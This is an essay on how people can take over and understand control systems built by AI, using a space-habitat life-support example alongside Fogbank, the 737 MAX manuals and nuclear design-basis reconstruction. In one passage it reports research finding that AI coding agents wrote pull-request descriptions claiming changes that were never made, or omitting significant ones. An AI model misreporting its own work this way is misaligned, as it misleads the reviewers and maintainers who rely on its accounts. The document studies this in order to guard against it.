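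NNSA saw the danger and had a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to allow two years of trial production, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute material as a backup. It did none of these things properly. Funding for the pilot plant stopped in 2003. Staff resumed work there in 2004 and found that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but did less work than planned. NNSA had dropped the substitute early on, partly because it was confident it could make the original material again. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process.

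In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

GAO puts the cost at $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for developing the substitute, and $24 million for keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby. GAO also says the delay in opening the new plant almost exactly matches the delay in the whole programme. It blames an unrealistic construction schedule, a dispute over safety rules and a programme manager without the authority to settle either. Forgetting the process therefore can't account for the whole cost, although a team that still knew it would presumably have needed less time for trial production.

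NNSA did relearn how to make Fogbank. It described the new material as "as good as, if not better than, the original product", in a statement reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Outsiders cannot check this because the material is classified. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, a short post about a Los Alamos article on the recovery, hints that an impurity was the key. If the original staff never knew that the impurity mattered, interviewing them before they retired would not have revealed this.

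The recovery counts against a strict reading of Naur, because a largely new team rebuilt a working capability from scant records. But the team learned by making batches, which fits his view that the theory comes from doing the work. NNSA could discard a bad batch, whereas a crew can't experiment freely with the air it is breathing. The crew would need its own version of the pilot plant, such as a simulator or a spare rig running the same controller. NNSA also had national laboratories and several years, and a crew might have neither.

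### When an AI is the builder

Naur argues that a program dies when the people who understood it leave. A program written by an AI may never have had anyone who understood it. Ginac (2026) builds on this difference in *Epistemological Debt*. He uses the term for the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain, and he describes two ways it grows.

He calls one of them non-construction. People who have no theory of the system accept AI-written changes without working through them, so they never form one. Years of experience don't prevent this, because a twenty-year veteran who joined the project last month also has no theory of the system.

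The other is divergence, in which someone who does have a theory of the system stops working out the changes, and the theory becomes outdated. Ginac imagines an engineer who designed a payment service's safeguard against charging customers twice. Over six months, she reviews and approves every AI-written change to the service, and all the tests pass. But one change gives each repeated payment a new identifier, so her safeguard treats it as a new payment. When customers report double charges, she checks the safeguard first and finds it working as she designed it. She remembers the system correctly, but as it was before the changes. An engineer who returned to a habitat after a year of AI updates could make the same mistake about its carbon dioxide remover, while a novice might start with fewer assumptions.

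Ginac separates both from inattention, where people have the knowledge but don't use it. If a reminder to check restores someone's performance, the problem was attention. If an engineer working without AI tools can diagnose faults in code she worked out herself but not in code that changed without her, and a reminder doesn't help, the problem is divergence. The distinction is useful in a handover because the remedies differ. The novice has to learn the system from scratch, whereas the returning engineer mainly needs to work through the changes made in her absence, which she can find in the change history.

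He also makes the testable prediction that organisations that rely more on AI will detect faults that no maintainer's theory covers as quickly as others do, but take longer to diagnose them. In the inequality given earlier, t(diagnose) grows while t(detect) stays the same. If he is right, a plant with excellent alarms and a clean test record could still run out of time.

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, divides the problem differently, into three kinds of debt, in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026). Technical debt, the familiar term, covers problems in the code that make it hard to change. Cognitive debt is the loss of shared understanding among the people responsible for the code. Intent debt is the lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons. In the cabin, two overlapping rules for exercise and extra crew might be technical debt. If nobody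 aboard knew how the program balances oxygen against pressure, that would be cognitive debt. Intent debt would mean that no record showed whether the second fan starts at 0.5% carbon dioxide to protect the crew, the fan motor or the power supply.

Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt while increasing cognitive debt and intent debt, so a crew could inherit clean code without understanding how it works or why it was designed that way. She adds that it is best to record the reasons for a decision when making it, because recovering them later can be impossible. The owner of an AI-built cabin should therefore record the reasons for its design in the operating documents before withdrawing the AI.

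Ginac and Storey disagree about whether rebuilding a program helps people understand it. Ginac argues that AI has made Naur's remedy of starting afresh easy but useless, since an AI can regenerate the program without anybody learning anything. Storey suggests having an AI agent reimplement a feature with different tests or design elements to restore understanding. Whether this works probably depends on who makes the choices. Engineers will learn a good deal about the problem if they write the tests themselves, compare two designs and decide between them, but if they just accept the new version, they will have a second program they don't understand.

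Ginac's assumption that an AI-written program lacks a theory is also debatable. By Ryle's criteria, a model might have a theory of a program if it can explain the program, justify it and change it well. Naur insists that the theory belongs to human beings because deciding what is relevant takes an understanding of the whole world, but that requirement doesn't obviously exclude a capable enough model. The question matters little in a handover, because a theory that only the AI had is lost when the AI is removed.

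These are frameworks, and neither author has measured the effects. Ginac writes that nobody has run the study he proposes, and his graph of complexity growing faster than comprehension is hypothetical. Storey's main example is a team of students who got stuck in week eight of a course because none of them could explain their earlier design decisions. Tavantzis and colleagues, who include Storey, reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other sources from practitioners. They found many accounts of people no longer understanding code that worked and passed its tests. These accounts are personal, and many were written in response to a post by Storey, although the reviewers left out any that only restated her position.

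### Experiments on AI-written code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether people understand code less well when they produce it by prompting an AI. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant was given three small Java programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They solved one by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. They were not told that a comprehension test would follow. The researchers checked that the participants' solutions worked, planted four errors in each and asked the participants to find them. For the third task, the researchers supplied a ready-made solution with five errors.

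| Code | Errors found | Average search time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants found about 11% more errors (8.5 percentage points) in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with the chatbot, and took 20% less time. After adjustment for experience, task and order, the estimated saving in time per error found was 22%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the effect is probably real but could be tiny. Using the chatbot saved an average of ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search for errors. That tradeoff is good for an invoice calculator but looks worse for an interlock, where an undetected error matters far more than ten minutes of programming.

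Part of the advantage may be memory. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. They looked for errors on the same day they programmed, and such memories would fade over the months before a real handover. How people used the chatbot also seems to matter. Those who kept more of its code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts were slower to find errors, but this analysis was unplanned, and people who work that way may differ in other respects.

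Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among 52 developers who were learning an unfamiliar Python library. As Oertel and colleagues summarise it, those with AI assistance scored lower on a later comprehension quiz, especially if they had delegated writing the code. Ginac reports that they were weaker on concepts, code reading and debugging. He counts this as evidence for non-construction but has no comparable evidence for divergence.

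*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result from an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants were randomly assigned one of the resulting programs to develop further without AI. There was no clear difference in their speed or code quality between the programs developed with AI and those developed without it. A further analysis suggested that any benefit to them from the earlier use of AI was small at most and highly uncertain.

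All of these results can be true at once, because the experiments compared different things:

| Experiment | Who had to understand the code | What differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oertel and colleagues | The people who had just produced it | Whether they wrote it or prompted for it |
| Shen and Tamkin | People learning a new library | Whether they had AI help while learning |
| Borg and colleagues | Newcomers working without AI | Whether the earlier developer had AI help |

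A program written with an AI assistant can be about as easy for strangers to change as one written without it, while its author learns less from producing it. The newcomers in Borg's experiment had not written the programs, so they had no author's knowledge to lose. Their success counts a little against Naur, since they made working changes to programs written by people they had never met. But the experiment did not follow the programs for the ten years that the compiler took to decay.

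Operators who take over an AI-built system are in much the same position as people reading unfamiliar code. In Oertel's experiment, the adjusted time per error found was 87 seconds for code participants had never seen, 42 for code they had prompted an AI to generate and 33 for code they had written themselves. Unfamiliarity with a program seems to matter much more than having prompted for it instead of writing it, though the comparison is imperfect because the unseen code had an extra error. Neither Oertel's experiment nor Borg's compared newcomers reading human-written code with newcomers reading code that an AI produced entirely on its own. A developer took part in writing every program in Borg's experiment, which dates from late 2024, before coding agents became common.

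Agents may well widen the gap. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent users scored substantially lower on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. The same could happen in plants, where an engineer may approve an agent's work without having seen most of the steps.

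Even so, small programming tasks are weak evidence about plants. Each task in Oertel's experiment involved one short method with a written description of the correct behaviour, and every planted error was visible in the text. A cabin's program can match its specification and still be wrong because a filter has aged or a sensor has drifted. To diagnose that, operators need to know the equipment, how long the air takes to respond, and corrections and timers that may not appear in the program. Operators also work in teams and have months to learn, which could make up for a poor start. Several of Oertel's participants expected the comprehension gap to grow with larger tasks, which is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Its percentages should not go into a safety case for a life-support system.

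### Asking an AI to explain the system

An obvious reply to Naur is that operators can ask the AI that built the system, or another model. His own cases partly support this. The compiler group succeeded because they could ask the original authors, and the customers of the monitoring system got their problems solved by consulting the manufacturer's fault-finders. A model could read all 200,000 lines quickly and answer questions at any hour, and an archived copy would remain available after human experts had retired. If it answered as well as those fault-finders did, operators would need to know much less of the theory themselves.

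None of the experiments above had plant operators question an AI during a fault, so the case for doing so rests on argument. The model has to be available when something goes wrong. The Mars ship can't reach a model in a remote data centre during the two to three weeks when the Sun blocks communication, and a model that shares a power supply or network with the failed controller may stop along with it. A crew would need a local copy on separate equipment, and would have to start it up occasionally to check that it still works. They also need enough time to question it. Carbon dioxide rises slowly enough in the cabin to allow hours of questions, but nobody should spend time typing them during a pressure leak that leaves nine minutes to respond.

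The model also needs the exact version of the program that is running, along with its current setpoints, tuning weights, timers and sensor corrections. If it reads last year's archived program, it may accurately explain rules that the AI has since replaced. Unless somebody saved the builder AI's working notes, a new session of the same model has to infer the reasons for the original design choices from the code.

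Operators then have to check the answers against the plant. Suppose carbon dioxide is rising in the 100 m³ cabin with four people aboard, and the model's diagnosis is that the remover still takes out half of what they breathe out. If so, the level should climb from 0.4% to about 0.54% in three hours, compared with about 0.67% if the remover has stopped completely. A crew member with a reliable handheld meter can tell these apart without trusting the model. Asking for a prediction with every explanation is therefore a good habit.

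The crew can check the model's answers about what the system does by watching the system, but not its answers about why somebody chose a limit. If the answer is that the second fan starts at 0.5% to protect its motor, watching the fan won't show whether that is the reason. The crew would need the recorded design rationale or at least the motor's data sheet. If neither exists, they should treat the answer as a guess, however fluent it is.

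People are not very good at keeping up such checks. Ten of Oertel's participants admitted examining the generated code only superficially, and six described repeatedly feeding error messages to a model and getting more code that did not work. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong. She warns against letting AI produce the explanations as well as the code, because a team can then seem to understand a system that no member has worked through.

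Which model the crew should consult also depends on the reason for the handover. After a brief takeover, the builder AI may be the best source available. If the owner withdrew it because it gave bad commands, its explanations deserve the same suspicion, and a model from another supplier would be a better choice. Even then, both models could make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading comment in the program. A crew who need a model for every change have not fully taken over the system, because they could not change it if they lost the model. They would learn more from the model beforehand by predicting how the cabin will respond to a fault, asking the model for its prediction, and then running the fault on a simulator to check both predictions.

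## Documentation from which people can run the system

A crew that can no longer consult the AI that built its controls depends on the system's documentation. Naur doubted that documents alone could pass on the theory of a program, and the crew will also need practice. But practice goes badly if the crew starts from a wrong description of the system.

Documentation is adequate if a qualified person who has never seen the system can use it to start, run and stop the system, diagnose faults, repair the equipment and modify the control logic. It makes sense to judge these tasks separately, because a manual that explains a normal start-up may not explain what to do when a sensor drifts.

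### The documents and the questions they answer

For the cabin air system, the set might look like this:

| Document | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Piping and instrument diagram | What connects to what, and where are the valves and sensors? |
| Control narrative, a plain-language account of each control sequence | What does the automation do in each mode, and in what order? |
| Cause-and-effect table | Which conditions start, stop, open or close each piece of equipment? |
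| Limits with their design rationale | Why this number, and what could go wrong if someone changes it? |
| Operating procedures | How does the crew start, run and stop the system? |
| Known failures | What has gone wrong before, and what fixed it? |
| Spare parts list | What fits, where is it, and does it need calibrating? |
| Change history | What is different from last year, and who changed it? |

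Suppose the carbon dioxide remover's fan has stopped. The cause-and-effect table lists two conditions that stop it, a closed inlet valve and a motor temperature above 80 °C. The crew use the diagram to find the inlet valve, which is open. The list of known failures includes two false readings from the motor's temperature sensor, so they hold a thermometer against the casing and find that the motor really is at 82 °C. The change history shows that the AI lowered the limit from 90 °C to 80 °C last month. The crew can find out why only from a record of the design rationale.

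Storey recommends decision records for this purpose, short notes of what somebody decided, why, and what they chose not to do. Losing the reason for a decision can be dangerous. *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (Imbro, 1991) describes how the owner of Arkansas Nuclear One, a power plant, removed some check valves (valves that let fluid flow only one way) from the design because of operational concerns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had approved the design on the understanding that it included them. Without them, a broken steam line combined with the failure of one power supply could have emptied both steam generators at once and cut off their emergency feedwater. A sentence on the drawing explaining why the valves were needed might have been enough to prevent their removal.

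Few owners will have time to document everything before an AI stops running the system. Imbro's category of essential design documents is a reasonable place to start. It covers the calculations behind safety limits and whatever operators and engineers need to respond quickly to an event, such as lists of setpoints, valves, instruments, fuses and electrical loads.

### One entry for carbon dioxide removal

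A manual might cover carbon dioxide removal like this:

> The carbon dioxide removal system keeps carbon dioxide at a safe level. If the level gets too high, check the system promptly and correct the problem.

This is true, but a crew can do almost nothing with it. They don't know what counts as high, what to check or how long they have. A usable entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
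| Applies to | Program version 14, with four people aboard |
| Trigger | The wall sensor reads above 0.6% for ten minutes |
| Action | Take a reading with the handheld meter. If it is more than 0.1 points lower, turn to the entry on sensor faults. Otherwise, confirm that the panel shows filter B as clean, close valve V1 and open valve V2. If filter B is not clean, go to the fallback |
| Expected response | The level stops rising within 20 minutes, then falls by about 0.09 points an hour |
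| Time limit | If the level has not fallen by 0.05 points after 90 minutes, go to the fallback. Have it running within ten hours of the trigger |
| Fallback | Put 2 kg of lithium hydroxide in the emergency canister every eight hours and run its fan. The 60 kg in stock lasts ten days |
| Reason | 0.6% is the top of the target range. The designers rejected 0.5% because exercise takes the cabin there most days. With no removal at all, the level reaches about 1.5% after ten hours, which leaves a margin below the 2% limit |

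The valves, filters and stock are imaginary, but the rates come from the earlier example of four people in a 100 m³ cabin. The expected response assumes that a clean filter removes carbon dioxide twice as fast as the crew produce it.

The reason for the ten-hour figure is useful even to a crew who never intend to change the program. If a fifth person arrives, carbon dioxide rises by about 0.115 percentage points an hour instead of 0.09, so it reaches 1.5% after about eight hours. A crew who know where the ten hours came from can work this out. Without the reason, they would probably keep using ten. An alarm response sheet could include a shorter version of the same entry.

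The entry's weak point is its time limit, which comes from a calculation. Operators at the Turkey Point nuclear plant relied on a time limit that nobody had tested. The valves that control emergency water to its steam generators ran on compressed air, with stored nitrogen as a backup. Imbro reports that the procedures and training assumed the nitrogen would last 15 to 20 minutes. After NRC inspectors questioned this in late 1985, a test showed that it lasted only 6 to 7 minutes. The alarm for low nitrogen pressure had also been lowered from 1,000 to 500 psi without an adequate safety evaluation, so the warning would have come late. The cabin's owner should therefore time the actual rise in carbon dioxide with the remover switched off, and write the measured figure and its date into the entry.

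### How documents become false

Some documents are wrong from the first day because the builders departed from the design. For example, a drawing might show the carbon dioxide sensor next to the bunks when the installers actually mounted it at the remover's outlet, where the air is cleaner. Comparing the drawing with the specification won't reveal the error, since the two agree. Imbro distinguishes verification, which checks that a document correctly reproduces its sources, from validation, which checks that the documents agree with the physical plant. Validation requires a walkdown, in which somebody carries the drawing through the plant, follows each pipe and reads each label. Imbro's team surveyed six utilities and found that some had no procedure requiring walkdowns before and after a modification.

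Other documents become inaccurate later, when someone changes the system. At Fort Calhoun, another nuclear plant, staff disconnected two of the 60 cells in a safety battery to reduce the voltage during charging. Engineers judged the remaining 58 cells sufficient using a 1979 list of electrical loads, which left out equipment connected since then. They also relied heavily on the plant's safety analysis report, which could be up to 18 months out of date. An AI that adjusts the cabin's logic every week could make dozens of changes in that time.

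Version binding ties each document to the exact program it describes. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The writers put the program's code on the document, and the controller's screen shows the code of the program now running. If the two differ, the crew know not to trust the document until someone has checked it. Setpoints, tuning weights and sensor corrections often sit outside the program file and need their own codes. A learned model also needs one, and if it keeps learning, its code changes with every update, so the owner has to freeze it before anyone can document it. Matching codes prove only that the writers worked from the right version, which they may still have misread.

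A document can also describe what somebody meant to build rather than what was built. An AI asked for an interlock may write that the oxygen valve closes above 1025 mbar even though the rule was never added to the program. People can check each statement by turning it into a test, such as setting the pressure in a simulator to 1026 mbar and seeing whether the valve closes. Storey calls specifications and tests of this kind executable intent, because a failure may show that the system has drifted from its purpose. To find omissions, people can go through each branch of the program and look for its description. People should choose the tests, or at least take them from a different source than the AI that wrote the text, since it could repeat the same mistake in both.

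A cold start can catch errors from any of these causes. In a cold start, people who have never worked on the system get only the documents. Using a simulator or a spare rig, they start the system from a complete shutdown, run it, find a planted fault, replace a part, make a small change to the logic and shut everything down again. An observer silently writes down each question, wrong turn and guess, and the writers then correct the documents. Each trial needs new people, because the previous group now know the system. This makes cold starts hard for a small crew to repeat, but one is still worth doing while the AI is available to help fill the gaps.

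### Errors in AI-written documentation

The most relevant measurement comes from software projects. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five AI coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, with a description for reviewers. The study scored how well each description matched its change, using clues such as whether the description's length suited the amount of code and whether the files it mentioned had changed.

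Only 1.7% of the descriptions scored as badly mismatched, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. But on a sample that two researchers had labelled by hand, the score missed 45% of the bad mismatches, and 26% of the descriptions it flagged were not bad mismatches. Correcting for both errors gives a rate of about 2.4%, though this is a rough estimate because the sample was not random. Neither the 1.7% nor the 2.4% includes partial mismatches.

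The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45% of them, the description claimed a change the code did not contain. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% consisted of generic or unfinished text. Some of the claimed but missing changes may have come from agents that never saved their work, since Gong and colleagues advise users to check that the agent has committed its changes. Reviewers accepted 28% of the badly mismatched requests, compared with 80% of the others. The accepted requests still put 115 misleading descriptions into the projects' histories, where a later maintainer could take them for fact.

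When AI summarised existing documents, it left information out more often than it made things up. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, 2026) reports an exploratory check of 80 summaries, in which about 48% were missing information and about 12% contained fabricated content. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), models answered 15 questions about code and, on average, gave answers containing false information to 58% of them. Grok 4 gave the fewest false answers, with six. Several other models with relatively few false answers scored lower overall because they left more out, so choosing a model that seldom invents things may result in a less complete manual.

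None of these experiments tested a plant manual, and *RubberDuckBench* used models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have replaced. The results therefore don't show that half of a cabin's documentation would be false. The kinds of error probably carry over better than the rates. A phantom change could be a documented interlock that the crew rely on but that doesn't exist, and an omission could be an undocumented interlock that stops their fan without explanation. Plant documentation also has to describe pipes and sensors, which an AI can't check by reading code.

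### The 737 MAX manuals

People made both kinds of error in the manuals for Boeing's 737 MAX. The omission was MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), a function that automatically pushes the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air becomes too large. In July 2014 Boeing gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page training presentation that included two slides on MCAS, according to the final report on the aircraft by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. A few hours later, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only far outside normal flight, and the FAA approved the removal.

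The committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. If he didn't, he was describing the old version of the system. His argument has some merit, because no manual can cover every function and a very long one makes important information hard to find. But a function belongs in the manual if its failure would require the crew to act, and MCAS clearly met that condition. It relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic. Company documents from 2015 to 2018 recorded this, but as far as the committee knew, the FAA, the airlines and the pilots had not heard of it. Even the chief project engineer who approved MCAS was unaware of all these facts. Pilots had no equivalent of the trigger, action and time limit given in the carbon dioxide entry.

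In October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of a Lion Air flight that crashed. The following March, it activated four times before an Ethiopian Airlines crash. The Lion Air accident had already made MCAS public, so knowing that it existed was evidently not enough to save an aircraft with this design.

The phantom was a warning called AOA Disagree, which lights up when the two sensors for the wing's angle differ by more than ten degrees for more than ten seconds. In August 2018 Boeing produced a manual for Lion Air with a description and picture of the working alert. Boeing had known for a year that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, including Lion Air's aircraft. The fault had arisen through a series of changes:

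1. In January 2014 Boeing decided that the alert should appear only on aircraft with an optional display. It reversed this in November.
2. Early in 2015 its supplier delivered software in which the alert worked on every aircraft.
3. In May 2015 Boeing reported a different problem, in which the alert could appear when the sensor data were invalid.
4. In July the supplier fixed that problem by making the software check for the optional display first. This disabled the alert on the more than 80% of aircraft without the display. Boeing tested the software and did not notice.

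Boeing found the fault in August 2017, put off the repair until 2020, and prepared a notice to airlines that it never sent. Testing each claim in the manual would have caught the fault, since someone only had to give an aircraft without the optional display two sensor readings more than ten degrees apart and wait ten seconds. Tying the manual to a software version would not have been enough by itself, because the writers could have copied the intended behaviour under the right version number.

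The crews had seconds to work out that they were sharing control with automation they did not know about. The crew of an AI-built cabin could face the same problem, though for most faults they would have hours. But an AI can add functions far faster than Boeing did, and nobody may think to ask whether each one belongs in the manual.

### Rebuilding the design bases of nuclear plants

In the 1980s, inspectors discovered that the reasons behind the designs of many operating US nuclear plants had gone missing. The missing information included the plants' design bases, which are the functions each system must perform and the values that limit its design. According to an NRC letter to plant owners, *Request for Additional Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)*, inspectors had found owners modifying plants without understanding them. At the Pilgrim plant, for example, nobody had a description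 of the high-pressure emergency cooling system, and Imbro reports that the training materials for it contained numerous inaccuracies. The NRC reports that most reactor owners then began reconstruction programmes to find missing documents and recreate some of them.

Imbro's survey shows how such a programme works when it goes well:

1. Engineers list what each system must do and which design values need proof, before they look at the archive. Otherwise, they find only what happens to be there. Only one of the six utilities had done this systematically.
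2. They search for the calculation or drawing that supports each item.
3. They check that each document is technically sound and matches the plant. Most of the utilities had left a technical review of the old calculations out of their programmes.
4. They rank the gaps by their importance to safety and recreate the essential documents first. For the rest, a test of the equipment may be enough. If engineers reanalyse a sample of pipe supports and find ample margin, for instance, they can leave the others until someone wants to modify one.

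The strong programmes had the utilities' own staff write part of the documents, which also taught the staff more about the design. A crew should probably write some of the cabin's documents for the same reason, even if an AI could produce all of them in an afternoon.

Reconstruction turned up many problems. NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) counted more than 3,100 event reports involving the design basis between 1985 and 1997. The yearly number rose from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997, probably because more people were looking and not because the plants had become so much worse. After team inspections at three plants, the NRC (1997) had asked every power plant owner to explain how it kept its plant and procedures consistent with the design bases.

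For 1997, owners traced 70% of the problems at least partly to errors in the original design, compared with 28% for deficient procedures and 14% for later modifications (many reports gave several causes). Searching for the lost reasons behind a design can therefore reveal that those reasons were wrong. Only a small fraction of the problems were potentially significant for risk, but the owners could not have known which ones without looking. The figures count reports and do not measure whether operators performed better with the new documents. The plants' owners, like the team that recovered Fogbank, also had far more engineers than a cabin crew would.

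### Handing over buildings and process plants

Recreating documents is expensive, so owners of buildings and process plants try to specify at the start what the builder must hand over. A search found explanations of why this goes wrong, but no field study that tested whether facility managers could run a building from its handover documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarising earlier work on building large facilities, points to poor understanding of how to integrate information, gaps in software and data standards, and obstacles in contracts, procurement and insurance. Contracts probably deserve the most attention, because a builder whose last payment depends on finishing the building has little reason to explain it. In a 2006 guide, NIST recommends that owners set an information strategy for the facility's whole life before they settle the detailed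 handover requirements and the project plan.

Zech and colleagues describe what managers of AI-run buildings may face. One building can have heating controls from the 1990s, lighting from 2010 and newer sensors, each with its own communication protocol, while its occupancy data are stored in yet another system. Many sensors fail without warning, and there is no common place to look things up. Someone taking over such a building would probably spend a lot of time just finding out what it contains.

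The oil and gas industry has gone further with CFIHOS, the Capital Facilities Information Handover Specification. Oil IT Journal's *Capital Facilities Information Handover Standard* traces it to an internal specification at Shell, which had found corroded valves that were missing from its maintenance system because nobody had given them tags. The article also says that the designers of Kashagan, an oilfield in the Caspian Sea, planned for about 15,000 tags, but the field ended up with around a million. *New initiative will ease information handover*, from the industry association IOGP, describes CFIHOS as rules that let the computers of owners, contractors and suppliers exchange facility information in a common form.

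Slides from CO-LaN (2019), a body that maintains software standards for chemical engineering, list the five parts of CFIHOS: requirements for the information, a dictionary of names for equipment and documents, a data model, guidance on carrying out a handover, and requirements for the software used. *IDO training* (2026), a set of slides on linking CFIHOS to a broader industrial vocabulary, describes the dictionary in more detail. The dictionary has separate classes for tags, which stand for functions in the plant, and equipment, the physical objects that perform those functions. It also lists the properties to record and the documents required for each class, as well as handover events.

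For the cabin, "second circulation fan" would be a tag, and the fan with serial number 4417 would be the equipment. When the crew replace that fan after it fails, the tag and its place on the diagram stay the same, but the serial number, power rating and spare parts change. An owner could require a data sheet, a wiring diagram and maintenance instructions for every fan, and a computer could then list the fans missing any of these. Such a list would have exposed Shell's missing valves if anyone had compared it with the plant. Oil IT Journal's *Oil country construction standards* reports that CFIHOS now covers operation, maintenance and decommissioning as well as the original handover.

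A complete package can still be wrong. An automated check can confirm that the carbon dioxide remover has a manual and that its time limit is given in hours, but it can't detect that the true limit is less than half the manual's figure, as it was at Turkey Point. CFIHOS mainly protects against missing and misfiled information, so an owner would still need walkdowns, tests and a cold start.

### Recovering a program from its records

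Sometimes the program itself is missing, because somebody lost the source or kept only a compiled version, but the plant's archive still holds a record of what went into and out of the controller. Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, tested whether a language model could reconstruct a PLC program from such records:

1. Software condenses the recording into a summary with the range of each variable, samples of output changes, the data around rare events, and possible rules. A constant delay between an input and an output, for example, suggests a timer.
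2. The model, Claude, writes a program without seeing the original.
3. An interpreter feeds the recorded inputs to the new program one control cycle at a time and compares its outputs with the recording.
4. The model sees some of the mismatches and revises the program. It gets at most three checks.

The 47 test programs came from public collections and included alarms, traffic lights and interlocks. Each recording had 4,000 cycles of a tenth of a second, or less than seven minutes of operation. Chang and Khan then tried the reconstructed programs on inputs the model had not seen:

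| Inputs | Average share of cycles with every output correct | Programs with every cycle correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original recording | 96.5% | 43 of 47 |
| New random inputs | 94.1% | 25 of 45 |
| Inputs chosen to trigger rare behaviour | 83.2% | 12 of 47 |

Most of the errors were in branches of the program that the recording never exercised. One reconstructed pulse generator was right in every cycle until the researchers tested it on inputs chosen to trigger rare behaviour, where it was right in only 13% of cycles. In an earlier trial, the model set a timer to 1 second instead of 1.5 because the recording showed only the timer's minimum length. When the model also received one recording of rare behaviour, average agreement on further inputs of that kind rose from 80% to 98% across the 31 programs that had needed the extra recording.

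Those unexercised branches are a serious problem for the cabin. If pressure has never exceeded 1025 mbar, the archive contains no example of the interlock shutting the oxygen valve, and the reconstructed program may lack it. Over-pressurising the cabin to find out would be unsafe, but the crew could run the test on a spare controller connected to a simulator, if the controller still holds the compiled program. If no such controller remains, they have to redesign the interlocks based on the hazards they must prevent.

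Chang and Khan also tried the method on data from a water-treatment test rig with real industrial controllers and a simulated plant. From 24 hours of records, the model reconstructed the rules for a pump and a valve, which then explained more than 99% of the variation in commands over another 64 hours. The data did not include the controller's true inputs, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. The archive had one reading a second, which would make short timers in other programs hard to determine precisely.

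All the model's programs came from one family of models, and the originals stayed the same throughout each recording. If a cabin's AI changed the logic every week, the archive would mix many programs together, and nobody would know where one stopped and the next began unless the change history had survived. The method also cannot recover the reasons behind design choices, such as why the second fan starts at 0.5% carbon dioxide.

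The replay step is useful even to a crew that has the program. They can feed yesterday's recorded inputs to the documented version and compare its commands with those the controller sent. On the water-treatment rig, a comparison like this detected a 96-second attack on the pump, with 12 false alarms in 64 hours. In the cabin, a persistent difference would probably mean that the controller is no longer running the program in the manual.

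## Control logic that people can read, predict and change

When a crew discover that the controller is no longer running the program in the manual, they have to read the program it is running. Their success depends on the program's legibility, which is how well a qualified person can read the control logic, predict what it will do and change it safely within a stated time. The time limit matters because an engineer with a month to spare can work out almost any program. In the earlier examples, the cabin crew had about 15 hours to deal with a carbon dioxide fault and nine minutes to deal with a leak.

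### Legible, correct and verified

A program can be easy to read and still be wrong. These two lines come from an imaginary oxygen controller written in Structured Text, a PLC language that looks like ordinary code:

```
IF Pressure > 1025 THEN OxygenValve := FALSE; END_IF;
IF Oxygen < 19.6 THEN OxygenValve := TRUE; END_IF;
```

The top line is the interlock that shuts the oxygen valve at high pressure, and the bottom line opens the valve when oxygen is low. Each is sensible by itself, but a PLC runs its program from top to bottom and sends only the final value to the valve. At 1030 mbar and 19.5% oxygen, the interlock sets the value to "shut", the next line changes it to "open", and the valve opens. Swapping the lines fixes the fault.

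Model checking would find this mistake automatically. An engineer gives the tool a model of the program and a property, such as "the oxygen valve is never open above 1025 mbar". The tool searches the states the program can reach for one that breaks the property and, if it finds one, lists the steps that lead there. If it finishes without finding one, the property holds for that model. The number of states makes this search difficult. Twenty on/off signals have about a million combinations, and adding a single 16-bit counter raises that to about 69 billion. Modern tools can treat many states together, but they still often run out of time.

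A program can also pass such a check and still be unreadable. Suppose an engineer converts a learned oxygen controller into a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions about the sensor readings, with 4,096 possible endings. A model checker proves that none of them opens the valve when the pressure is above 1025 mbar. The crew can rely on that proof, but they still can't predict how the tree will respond to an unusual mix of readings, or tell which endings to change when a fifth person arrives.

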